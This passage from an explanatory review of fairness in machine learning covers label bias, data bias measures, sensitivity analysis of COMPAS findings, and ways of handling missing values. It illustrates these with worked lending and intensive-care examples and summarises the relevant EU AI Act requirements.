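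The other errors may still be unevenly spread. Guha and colleagues point out that their detectors may mainly find the kinds of error that affect the majority. Detectors are likely to have particular trouble with label bias. If most of group B's repayers with a "yes" flag are recorded as defaulters, a model that can identify the group learns that such people default, and the correct labels then look suspicious.

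Guha and colleagues also tested how automated cleaning affects fairness. They trained 26,400 models, some on data with their original errors and others on data in which software had filled in blanks, replaced outliers or flipped suspicious labels. In most configurations, cleaning had no significant effect on fairness. Depending on the type of model, it worsened fairness in 25% to 32% of configurations and improved it in 14% to 16%.

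The averages combine repairs that had very different effects. When groups were defined by a single attribute, replacing outliers worsened equal opportunity in 49% of cases and improved it in 4%. Flipping suspicious labels improved equal opportunity in 81% of cases but worsened demographic parity in more than three quarters. Guha and colleagues never changed the labels in the test data, so these results measure fairness against the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased against one group, an apparent improvement may not be real.

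### Data bias profiles

Since re-checking is expensive, researchers have looked for measures that a team can calculate from its own dataset. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) propose a data bias profile that separately measures three faults: underrepresentation (a group has few records), label bias, and proxies (features that reveal group membership).

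To learn how much each fault matters, Ceccon and colleagues added it deliberately to seven datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two collections of medical images. They

- removed between 20% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's training records;
- changed between 20% and 100% of that group's positive training labels to negative;
- removed the features most closely related to the group, one by one, to weaken the proxies.

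They left the test data unchanged and measured the gap in true positive rates. The Adult dataset appears twice below because they analysed it once by gender and once by marital status.

| Dataset and attribute | Gap before changes | All of the group's records removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 8 points | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
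| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (US census), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight rows, and it narrowed the gap in one. Flipping all the positive labels significantly widened the gap in six. The exceptions were COMPAS and Folktables, where race is hard to predict from the other features, so the model has little means of treating the groups differently. Flipping all the positive labels is an extreme test, but flipping a fifth of them significantly widened the gap in four rows.

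Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises underrepresentation in training data, and they suggest using scarce, high-quality records from disadvantaged groups for testing first. They warn against treating the result as a reason to neglect inclusion. The result also comes from groups for which a model trained on everyone else happened to work about equally well. A group whose features relate differently to the outcome would probably suffer more from being left out. The test labels may have been faulty too, since those in COMPAS come from the police records that Fogliato and colleagues question.

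The profile measures underrepresentation as the difference between the groups' shares of the data. It measures proxies by how well a model can predict the group from the other features. Its label-bias measure, the separation difference, starts from the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The measure is the average of two differences:

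separation difference = ½ × [AUC(A⁺, B⁻) − AUC(B⁺, A⁻)] + ½ × [AUC(A⁺, A⁻) − AUC(B⁺, B⁻)].

Here A is the advantaged group, B is the disadvantaged group, and the signs show the observed labels. The first bracket is large when group A's positives are easy to rank above group B's negatives but group B's positives are hard to rank above group A's negatives. The second is large when the model separates positives from negatives better within group A than within group B. Positives in group B that are mislabelled as negatives should increase the second bracket, because some of the group's recorded negatives then look like positives. They can also increase the first if other features reveal the group, because the model then learns to give group B lower scores.

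When Ceccon and colleagues added each fault to the datasets, the measure for that fault generally rose and the other two stayed fairly flat, although on COMPAS the label-bias measure barely moved. Even where adding label bias raised the label-bias measure, this does not show that a high value in an unfamiliar dataset comes from label bias.

That reading holds only if the groups' true base rates are equal, an assumption not stated in the paper. Suppose the credit flag is "yes" for 90% of repayers and "no" for 90% of defaulters in both groups, and other features reveal the group. If 60% of each group repay and all labels are correct, the separation difference is zero. If a third of group B's repayers are recorded as defaulters, it rises to 0.14. But if all labels are correct and only 40% of group B repay, it is 0.09, because the model correctly gives group A higher scores. A lender that took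 0.09 as evidence of label bias would start changing labels that were already correct.

The measure can also miss label bias. In this example, if no feature reveals the group, the two brackets cancel and the score is zero, even with a third of the repayers mislabelled. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ, and they give no threshold above which a dataset is too biased. The profile is most useful for comparing datasets and deciding which one needs a closer look.

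### How much label bias would overturn a finding

When nobody can re-check the labels, a team can still ask how wrong they would have to be to change its conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues call this sensitivity analysis, after a similar practice in studies of cause and effect. They write α for the share of a group whose true label is positive but whose observed label is negative. In the basic version, the other group's labels are correct and no negative case is recorded as positive. If P is the share of the group with a positive observed label and TP the share that the model also predicts as positive, then

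TP / (P + α) ≤ true positive rate ≤ (TP + α) / (P + α).

The lower limit applies if the model rejected all the hidden positives, and the upper one if it approved them all.

In the lender example at the start, the true positive rate was 90% in group A and 70% in group B. In group B, the model approved 28 of 40 recorded repayers and 6 recorded defaulters. If 6% of group B are hidden repayers, the group's true positive rate is between 61% and 74%, and the gap is between 16 and 29 points. A larger α cannot bring the gap below 16 points, because the model approved only six recorded defaulters and any other hidden repayers must be among those it rejected. The finding that group B's repayers fare worse therefore holds under any amount of this kind of label bias. However, five hidden repayers among the approved applicants would be enough to reverse the finding that the model is less accurate for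 group B (82% against 86%).

Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to a public dispute about COMPAS, the commercial risk score that the COMPAS dataset is named after. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the score had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Critics of that report replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. They attributed the unequal error rates to unequal rates of reoffending.

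A small amount of unrecorded reoffending could overturn the calibration finding. If 4% of White defendants had reoffended without being arrested, the score could fail the calibration test, depending on which defendants they were. At 7%, it would fail in every case. In a second test, which compares the groups at each score level, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to make the score fail if all of them had a score of 8.

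The critics' explanation of the error rates was little better supported. If 12% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two groups would have the same rate of reoffending. But for most ways of distributing those people across the scores, the gaps in error rates would be even larger than observed.

Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues used sentencing data from Pennsylvania to build a score that appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If 3% of White offenders had reoffended without being arrested, the score could have been calibrated. In that case, a developer who adjusted the score to match arrests would lower White offenders' scores and introduce a bias.

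The method does not estimate α, so a team still has to judge whether 4% or 7% is plausible, using surveys in which people report their own offences or, in other fields, re-checked labels. The limits can also be too wide to be useful. With α at 12%, the AUC of COMPAS for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Assumptions about who escapes arrest would narrow the range, but the data cannot confirm them. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), a later study that uses causal models for the same purpose, describes this work as one of the earliest sensitivity analyses in the field.

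### What EU law will require

The European Union will soon require developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, to examine their data. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, they must check their datasets for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. They must also identify relevant gaps in the data and state what the data are supposed to measure, which is the question to ask of any label. A recital in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the data, "including the labels", should be as free of errors as possible.

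The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, gives the date of application as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed the original dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, and the others were still in development. Ceccon and colleagues note that the law does not specify how developers should detect bias, so for now developers have to choose their own checks and justify them.

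## Training a fair model when features are missing

When one group has more blanks than another, collecting the missing values would raise the accuracy ceiling, but this is often impossible. A hospital cannot go back and test patients it discharged years ago, so the team has to train on incomplete records. It can

- delete the incomplete records;
- impute the missing values and then train as usual;
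- impute them but keep a missingness indicator for each feature;
- train separate models for records that lack different features;
- use decision trees that accept missing values.

Most fairness interventions need complete data, so the choice of how to handle missing values comes before the intervention and limits what it can achieve. The following example has 1,000 past loan applicants, half in group A and half in group B, with a credit flag as the only feature. The flag is missing for most of group B's defaulters, perhaps because people with poor credit were reluctant to supply it.

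| | Flag "yes" | Flag "no" | Flag missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 225 | 25 | 0 |
| Group A, defaulted | 25 | 225 | 0 |
| Group B, repaid | 225 | 25 | 0 |
| Group B, defaulted | 5 | 45 | 200 |

Where the lender has the flag, it is as reliable as in the earlier examples, in both groups.

### Deleting incomplete records

Deletion is the simplest option, and for a long time it was the usual one in fairness research. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) found that the most common fairness libraries either removed rows or columns with missing values or assumed that the user had already done so. In Adult, deleting rows mainly removes the people whose occupation or type of employer is blank, about 6% of the records. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that values were missing completely at random (MCAR) in Adult, in the COMPAS records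 and in a list of Titanic passengers, so the remaining rows are not a random sample.

In the example, deletion leaves group B with 250 repayers and 50 defaulters, so its repayment rate appears to be 83% when it is really 50%. Deletion has introduced selection bias. The same can happen with real data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that the gap between groups in positive outcomes was usually smaller in rows with missing values than in complete rows, so deleting the incomplete rows tends to widen the gap. Jeong and colleagues cite advice from statisticians against deletion even when only 2% or 3% of values are missing.

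Deleting incomplete records also doesn't help with new cases. A lender can drop them from its training data, but it must still decide on applicants whose flag is blank.

A milder alternative keeps the incomplete records but gives them less weight in training. If a share c of the records with a given group and label is complete, each complete record gets a weight of 1/c and each incomplete one a weight of c. Only 50 of group B's 250 defaulters have a flag, so c is 0.2 and the weights are 5 and 0.2. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and synthetic data with values missing at random (MAR), this brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer, improving their ratio by 5% to 20% once more than 5% to 10% of the records were incomplete. Accuracy fell by less than 4%. On COMPAS data that also had selection bias, combining the weighting with resampling improved the ratio by more than 35%, and accuracy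 fell by less than 3%.

Resampling here means duplicating or dropping records until group and label are unrelated. This is reasonable if the groups' true base rates are equal and selection bias made them look different. If the true rates differ, the model is trained on data that misrepresents the real population.

### What imputation loses

A lender that treats a blank flag as information will approve applicants with a "yes" and reject everyone else. This rule is right for 920 of the 1,000 applicants, or 92%. If the lender instead fills each blank with the most common value, which is "yes" (480 records against 320), the 200 defaulters with blank flags look like good applicants, and the best possible accuracy drops to 72%.

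| | Model uses the blanks | Blanks filled with "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in group A | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy in group B | 94% | 54% |
| False positive rate in group A | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate in group B | 2% | 82% |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy under exact equalized odds | 90% | 54% |

Imputation creates most of the gap here, and a fairness intervention then reduces accuracy further. When the model can see which values are missing, enforcing exact equalized odds lowers accuracy by 2 points. After imputation, it lowers accuracy by 18 points, because no rule can exceed 54% accuracy in group B and the model has to become equally inaccurate in group A. Imputing the most common value within each group would not help, since "yes" is also the most common recorded value in group B.

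In this example, filling the blanks with "no" would keep accuracy at 92%, because the 200 defaulters would join the applicants whom the lender rejects anyway. A lender that tried both values and compared the results would find the better one.

For some data, however, no fill-in value works, as Feng and colleagues proved. In their example, the only feature is either one or zero. It is missing for every positive case and present for every negative case, and half the negatives have each value. If 30 people in 100 are positive, the data contain 30 blanks, 35 ones and 35 zeros. A model that treats blanks as a separate value can classify everyone correctly. If the developer fills the blanks with ones, the 30 positives look the same as 35 of the negatives. The most accurate model then predicts "negative" for everyone and is right 70% of the time. Filling with zeros has the same result.

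The general theorem covers any share of positives a below one third and any tolerated gap. For each such a, there are data on which

best accuracy after imputation ≤ best accuracy with the blanks − a.

This holds for every imputation method, every type of model and any amount of training data. Because a is below one third, negatives outnumber positives at each value. If a were larger, predicting "positive" for the mixed cases would be more accurate, and in this construction the loss never exceeds 33 points.

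Feng and colleagues state the theorem for equalized odds, but the loss in their construction comes from lost information, not from the fairness constraint. The feature has the same relation to the label in both groups, so any model that uses only this feature satisfies equalized odds exactly, before and after imputation. A developer with no fairness rule would therefore lose the same 30 points. The lender example shows how a constraint can add to such a loss when missing values are concentrated in one group.

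The theorem also applies only to some datasets, and in real records other features usually carry part of the lost information. In the theorem, imputation means filling a blank with a value that the feature can take, which excludes entering −1 for an unknown income. Entering −1 keeps the blanks recognisable, so a flexible model such as a decision tree can treat them separately.

### Methods that keep the information

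Missingness indicators are the simplest remedy. Feng and colleagues replace each blank with zero, add one indicator per feature and apply an existing fairness intervention to the enlarged data. In a linear model, which scores each case by adding up its weighted features, this amounts to learning the fill value. If income has a weight of 0.02 per thousand dollars and its indicator has a weight of 0.8, the model treats a blank as an income of 0.8/0.02 = 40 thousand dollars. Training sets this number to improve predictions, so it may not be close to the missing incomes.

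An indicator shifts the score by a fixed amount and doesn't change the other weights. That can be too rigid, because a lender may want to rely more on payment history when income is unknown. Affinely adaptive classification allows this. For every pair of features, it adds a term that equals the value of one feature when the other is missing and zero otherwise. The weight of payment history can then be 1.0 for applicants with a recorded income and 1.6 for the rest. These terms make the model larger. With 20 features, five of which have missing values, it needs 95 of them.

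Clustering by missingness pattern trains separate models for records with different missing features. The algorithm starts with all the records and considers splitting them by whether a given feature is missing. It chooses the split that most reduces the total error of the linear models fitted to the two parts, then tries to split each part again. Every cluster must contain a minimum number of records and a reasonable balance of groups, because a fairness constraint means little in a cluster with only a few people from group B. The developer then applies a fairness intervention within each cluster.

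Feng and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to show when separate models are necessary. It has 2,400 records and two features, and the second feature is missing in 800 of the records. A low value of the first feature indicates a positive label when the second feature is present and a negative label when it is missing. A missing-value indicator cannot reverse the first feature's weight, so a single linear model with indicators did much worse than clustering, which was almost perfectly accurate and had very little disparity. With one of the interventions, ordinary imputation could match that low disparity only at an accuracy no better than guessing.

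FairMissBag works with any type of model, including non-linear ones. It

1. draws a new sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement, keeping the number of records for each combination of group and label;
2. adds missingness indicators and imputes the blanks in this sample separately;
3. trains a model on it with a fairness intervention;
4. repeats these steps, 10 or 20 times in the experiments, and picks one of the models at random for each prediction or averages their scores.

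Picking a model at random preserves the fairness guarantee, because a mixture of models, like the coin-flipping lender's, never has a larger gap than the least fair model in it.

Decision trees can handle missing values without imputation. A tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether income is above $40,000, and normally cannot sort a case when the value it needs is missing. Under a rule called missing incorporated as attribute, training also sets which branch missing values follow at each question. In the lender example, the tree would send missing values down the "no" branch and reach 92%.

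Jeong and colleagues combined this rule with a fairness penalty in a method called Fair MIP Forest. A standard tree algorithm picks one question at a time, but theirs chooses all the questions and branches together to minimize error plus a penalty on the gap. The penalty can apply to differences in accuracy, in either error rate or in both. Solving this exactly takes a long time, so they train many trees on small random batches, stop each search early and combine the results. On three real datasets, including the survey of high school students, the forest compared well with existing fair methods trained on imputed data. Feng and colleagues object that the optimization can still take a lot of computation. XGBoost, a widely used tree program, also accepts missing values, but Jeong and colleagues point out that it needs a smooth measure of error, and most group fairness measures are not smooth.

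### When keeping the information improved results

Feng and colleagues tested the linear methods on COMPAS and a reconstruction of Adult, in which they created missing values. With MCAR or MAR values, indicators and affinely adaptive classification performed about as well as ordinary imputation. With MNAR values, both did significantly better than imputation, especially in accuracy. Clustering rarely found a useful split on these datasets.

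They created the MNAR values in a way that favoured indicators. In COMPAS, they erased the number of prior convictions for 40% of the defendants who reoffended and 10% of those who did not. If half of all defendants reoffend, four fifths of those with a blank are reoffenders, so a blank strongly predicts reoffending. In Adult, the chance of a missing value for capital gains also depended on the label, income. Values can be MNAR without such a direct link to the label, and indicators would then help less.

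The high school survey is a better test because its missing values occurred naturally. The task was to predict students' mathematics scores from 11 features. With FairProjection, all three linear methods gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than imputation. With DispMistreatment, which limits the gap in false negative rates during training, indicators helped only marginally, and affinely adaptive classification raised accuracy but widened the gap. Indicators also improved three other interventions, including the reductions method and reject option classification, but not equalized-odds post-processing.

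FairMissBag had equally mixed results on the same survey. It improved the reductions method with nearest-neighbour or iterative-regression imputation, and it improved equalized-odds post-processing with nearest-neighbour or average imputation. With FairProjection, it usually raised accuracy but widened the gap. Its clearest success was again on COMPAS with MNAR values, where both accuracy and fairness improved greatly with all three imputation methods.

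Feng and colleagues recommend choosing between these methods by comparing them on held-out data. Indicators are sensible to try first because they are easy to add and interpret, and they usually did about as well as the more complex linear methods. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew every person's group. Unrecorded groups are a separate problem.

### Choosing a value to fill in

If the blanks say little about the label, the developer still has to fill them, and an imputation method can be more accurate for one group than for another. Jeong and colleagues derived the size of this difference for the simplest case, in which values are MCAR within each group and the developer fills every blank with the one value that minimises the average squared error. The difference in squared error between the groups is

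|(p_A − p_B)(m_A − m_B)² + V_B − V_A|,

where p is a group's share of the blanks, m its average value and V the variance of its values. Suppose incomes average $50,000 in group A and $30,000 in group B, with equal variances, and three quarters of the blanks belong to group A. The best single value is $45,000. It is $5,000 too low for the average person in group A and $15,000 too high for the average person in group B.

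Jeong and colleagues suggest filling in missing values with each group's own average instead of the overall average, where that is legal and ethical. This works if the values are missing at random within each group, but Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) proved in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that it can backfire otherwise. Suppose the recorded results of a blood test average 80 in group B and 70 among all patients. If doctors order the test for group B only when they expect a high result, the unrecorded values may average 65. The group average is then too high by 15 and the overall average by only 5. If doctors had tested group B at random, the group average would be right. Both situations produce the same recorded data, so the hospital has to know how doctors decide whom to test.

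How accurately a method reconstructs missing values is a poor guide to how well the resulting model predicts. Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter*, removed values from complete datasets so they could measure how close each imputed value was to the original. Methods that reconstructed the values better also tended to give better predictions, but the rank correlation was only 0.16 to 0.32. MissForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, ranked second for reconstructing numerical values in one set of experiments, yet filling gaps with simple averages often led to better classifiers.

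Cruder methods can also appear fairer. In simulations, deleting incomplete rows or filling in the most common value sometimes gave smaller gaps between groups than nearest-neighbour imputation, which copies values from similar records, though often with lower accuracy. The gap alone is hard to interpret, because a model that has lost useful information about everyone may treat the groups more equally without making better decisions for either.

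In the largest comparison, *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) used the Shades-of-Null benchmark to test 29,736 combinations of datasets, imputation methods and models. No method was best for all types of missingness. The trade-offs between predictive performance, fairness and stability depended on why values were missing, the imputation method and the kind of model trained on the imputed data. The tests included cases in which several missingness mechanisms occur together, which is likely in real records, since one applicant may forget a question and another may skip it for a reason. A ranking from someone else's data is therefore weak evidence, and developers need to repeat the comparison on their own data.

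### Missing tests in intensive care

Jeanselme and colleagues describe several ways in which unequal care leads to missing data in medical records. Some patients have poor access to care and so get fewer tests. Guidelines based on one group can also miss another's symptoms. For example, women with heart failure may report fatigue where men report chest pain, and so may not get the tests that chest pain would trigger. Doctors also order tests when they already suspect something, which makes the absence of a test informative.

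The researchers then used MIMIC III, a public database of intensive care records, to predict whether a patient would die within the week after the first day. They had the latest results of 67 laboratory tests for 36,296 adults, but many values were missing because no patient has every test. Women, Black patients and publicly insured patients had a similar number of different tests to other patients but fewer test orders, so the model used older results for them.

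AUC, the usual measure of performance, was almost the same whether missing values were filled in with the average of all patients (0.745) or with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients (0.744). Jeanselme and colleagues then assumed that the hospital gives priority to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted how many of the patients who died the model would have left out. Among those who died, Black patients were less likely than others to be left out when the model used overall averages, but more likely when it used separate averages.

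Adding missingness indicators improved predictions overall but sometimes widened the gaps between groups. With an imputation method that estimates each missing result from the other features several times and averages the resulting predictions, the indicators raised the AUC from about 0.74 to 0.79. But when the imputation used the patient's sex or type of insurance, adding indicators also widened the AUC gaps between women and men and between publicly and privately insured patients. The same approach gave the smallest gap of any method between Black and non-Black patients and the largest between the insurance groups.

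These results qualify the advice to keep indicators. Feng and colleagues measured the whole curve of accuracy against fairness after an intervention, whereas Jeanselme and colleagues applied no intervention. An indicator can raise the best result an intervention could reach and still widen the gap in a model trained without an intervention. The test set in the hospital study had only about 3,600 patients, so the gaps between its subgroups are uncertain.

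Few developers check for such effects. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review that found 65% of papers on clinical machine learning mention missing data, but only 24% examine how their handling of it affects their conclusions. They recommend training the model with several imputation methods and reporting the gap under each. If records will be as incomplete when the model is used as they were in training, the hospital can choose the method with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. If staff will start recording more, the spread between methods indicates how uncertain the fairness result is.

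### When missingness changes between training and use

The pattern of missing values may change once a model is in use. In the simplest case, the developer and the user impute differently. Jeong and colleagues note that a developer may not describe the imputation in detail, or may withhold the averages because they reveal private information, so the user has to estimate them from new data. Suppose the lender in the example fills blanks with "no" when training its model, and a branch fills them with "yes" when using it. The false positive rate in group B jumps from 2% to 82%, even though the model has not changed.

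For values that are MCAR within each group, Jeong and colleagues proved a limit on this effect:

gap in use ≤ gap in training + K × (p_A d_A + p_B d_B).

Here p is the share of missing values in a group, d measures from 0 to 1 how much the imputed records differ between training and use, and K is the largest possible error on a single case. A model with no gap in training can therefore have a large gap in use, and the group with more missing values contributes more to the limit.

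The data can also change between training and evaluation. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) simulated this for a model that predicts acute kidney injury. The researchers removed half of the women from the training data and half the values of one blood test from the evaluation data. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.791 and a largest fairness violation of 0.040. Adding a fairness constraint cut the violation to 0.019 and lowered the AUC only to 0.786. Applying the same constraint to a model restricted to features whose relation to the outcome stayed stable gave an equally small violation and an AUC of 0.808, higher than the ordinary model's. To use this method, a developer must know which features will remain stable.

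Salvador and colleagues studied changes in missingness between training and use on 36 datasets, but did not measure fairness. When the share of missing values changed, models with standard imputation reached about 70% of their accuracy on complete data. Models with task-aware imputation reached 82%. This method starts from a standard estimate and learns corrections to it together with the classifier, to improve predictions, with a penalty for moving far from the starting estimate. When the missingness mechanism changed instead, models with task-aware imputation reached 84%, compared with 72% for the best standard method.

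The averages conceal some losses. The table compares task-aware imputation with the best standard method in each case.

| Values missing in training | Values missing in use | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points |

The mechanism behind the missing values mattered as much as the amount missing. Task-aware imputation gained 15 to 18 points when values became MNAR in use, but lost 1 to 3 points when they became MAR. When nothing changed between training and use, it was not significantly better than filling in averages. It is therefore worth the extra complexity mainly when a developer expects records to become much less complete. Salvador and colleagues also warn that it may amplify biases. The corrections depend on the training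 labels, so if those labels are biased against one group, the imputed values can be biased too.

### Risks of missingness indicators

An indicator gives people a reason to withhold information. Feng and colleagues point out that someone may hide a value if it would count against them more than a blank would. In the linear model that treats a missing income as $40,000, every applicant who earns less gains by leaving the box empty. As more of them do so, defaults among applicants with blanks rise. The lender's next model will then treat blanks more harshly, including for people who cannot document their income. If blanks are more common in group B because more of its members lack that documentation, the indicator penalises the group for missing records.

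Honest applicants can also be treated arbitrarily. Two imputation methods with the same overall accuracy may lead to opposite decisions about the same person, and clustering may assign someone to a less favourable or less accurate model than another cluster's. Feng and colleagues ask whether a system should decline to make predictions about people with too many missing values, who would then need to be served in some other way.

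Changes in recording practice are harder to notice, because they can happen without anyone acting strategically. The reviews that Jeanselme and colleagues cite suggest that whether a doctor ordered a test can predict the outcome better than the test's result. A model with missingness indicators learns this association. If the hospital begins to test every patient on arrival, the presence of a result no longer shows that a doctor was concerned, but the model still predicts higher risk because of it.

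In the lender example, suppose a new application form omits the credit flag for a random half of group B. The model has learned that a blank means default, so it now rejects half of the group's repayers, and their true positive rate falls from 90% to 45%. A model trained with blanks filled as "yes" would have approved those people. The lender can catch the change by continuing to count blanks by group after the model goes into use, because the share of missing flags among new applicants will rise long before the lender learns who would have repaid.

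## Choosing the labels against which accuracy is measured

Wrong labels distort measured accuracy even when no feature is missing. A fairness intervention that corrects a model's mistakes can then appear to make the model less accurate.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group repaid a loan. The records are correct for group A but list 100 of group B's repayers as defaulters. A perfect model approves the 500 repayers in each group and nobody else. Checked against the records, it gets these results:

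| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% (400 of 400) |
| False positive rate | 0% | 16.7% (100 of 600) |

The model passes demographic parity, which compares approval rates without using the labels. It also passes equal opportunity, because the errors removed 100 people from group B's recorded repayers but added nobody. The 400 who remain are all real repayers, and the model approves them all. It fails equalized odds because the other 100 are recorded as defaulters, so correctly approving them counts as 100 false positives. To enforce equalized odds on these records, a lender would have to make a perfect model less accurate, for example by approving about 83 of group A's defaulters.

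The true positive rate calculated from the records is correct in this case only because the model is perfect. If a model rejected exactly the 100 mislabelled people, its actual true positive rate in group B would be 80%, but the rate calculated from the records would be 100%.

### Models with the same measured loss

A model trained on these records may learn to repeat the errors, for instance if all 100 people applied at the same branch. If it does, it approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The lender can reach demographic parity in several ways.

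| Model | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the records | 100% | 95% |
| Also approves the 100 mislabelled repayers | 95% | 100% |
| Also approves 100 real defaulters in group B | 95% | 90% |
| Rejects 100 repayers in group A | 95% | 90% |

Every way of reaching parity lowers accuracy by 5 points when accuracy is measured against the records. But approving the mislabelled repayers removes all the mistakes when decisions are compared with who actually repaid, while either of the other two changes doubles them. Approving 100 more people in group B raises true accuracy only if more than half of them actually repaid.

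Wrong labels also distort the measured gap between groups. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured it for models that trace the outline of an object in a picture. The researchers corrupted labels in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and scored the models against both the corrupted and the clean labels. At a corruption level of 50%, the gap measured on the corrupted labels was 11.4 points, which exaggerated the true gap of 5.5. At 75%, the measured gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap grew to 17.0, so the corrupted labels concealed part of it.

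### Simulations with known true labels

For years, most researchers expected fairness to lower accuracy, because a fairness rule excludes some models and the best remaining model cannot be more accurate than the best of all of them. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) pointed out that researchers applied this argument inconsistently. They gave biased labels as a reason for fairness interventions, then used the same labels to judge the results. If the true label doesn't depend on group membership, a model that predicts different rates for two groups must be wrong about at least one of them, and correcting it could raise accuracy on the true labels.

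Testing this requires true labels, so Wick and colleagues simulated them. They generated some datasets from scratch, with equal base rates, and then changed some labels to the disadvantage of one group. For others they started from the COMPAS records, treated the recorded rearrests as the truth and added label bias. They compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones:

- a classifier trained with reweighing;
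- a classifier with a penalty for unequal predictions on the training data;
- a semi-supervised classifier, which applies the same penalty to people whose labels are unknown.

The semi-supervised classifier minimises

error on labelled cases + η × (p̄_A − p̄_B)²,

where p̄ is the average predicted probability of a positive label among a group's unlabelled members and η sets the weight of the penalty. This works because demographic parity depends only on predictions. A lender could calculate the penalty from all its application forms, including those of people it rejected.

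The fair classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias. For the COMPAS data, the researchers found this advantage on test data that they had subsampled to equalise the base rates. When they kept the original base rates, the fair classifiers were less accurate than the ordinary one at first and became more accurate only after the researchers had added enough label bias.

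In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. The classifiers trained with reweighing or with the penalty on training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, because a model that approves equal shares of both groups in an unrepresentative sample approves too many people from the disadvantaged group once positive cases appear at their normal rate. All three classifiers lost accuracy as selection bias increased. The semi-supervised classifier stayed close to parity throughout and was more accurate than the ordinary one, even when measured against the biased labels.

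This success depended on unlabelled data without selection bias. A reviewer for the 2019 NeurIPS conference called that assumption a critical limitation because it is not obvious how to collect such data, and also objected to the use of synthetic data. The reviewers agreed to accept the paper for its ideas, though they found its experiments weak.

Wick and colleagues' argument can also look circular, because they assume that the true labels are fair and conclude that fairness improves accuracy. They reply that a random classifier is fair too, so fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy. Their assumption makes it possible for fairness and accuracy to improve together, and they use simulations to test whether this happens.

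Favier and colleagues later explained these results mathematically. Legast and colleagues also found no trade-off when they trained models on deliberately biased student records and tested them on the original records. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that on data from a "fair world", different fairness criteria should also stop conflicting.

### Correct labels but unequal information

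Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features describe one group less clearly, for example because its members had fewer opportunities to show their ability. That makes the group's positive and negative cases harder to tell apart. Dutta and colleagues measure this separability with Chernoff information,

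C = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σₓ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u,

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among negative and positive cases. The less the two distributions overlap, the larger C is and the fewer errors the best classifier makes.

In their example, the only feature is an exam score with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is positive. Positive cases average 4 in both groups. Negative cases average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so C is 2 in group A and 1.125 in group B. The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 in group A and 2.5 in group B. These cut-offs miss 2.3% of positive cases in group A and 6.7% in group B, which violates equal opportunity. Lowering group B's cut-off to 2 makes the miss rates equal but classifies more negative cases as positive.

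| Cut-off in group B | Positives rejected | Negatives accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, real scores | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 2, real scores | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| 2, if negative cases averaged 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The last row describes what Dutta and colleagues call an ideal distribution. The fair cut-off loses 2.4 points of accuracy on the real scores, but it would be the most accurate choice if group B's scores were as informative as group A's. Dutta and colleagues prove that such a distribution always exists when one group is less separable than the other, and conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal data.

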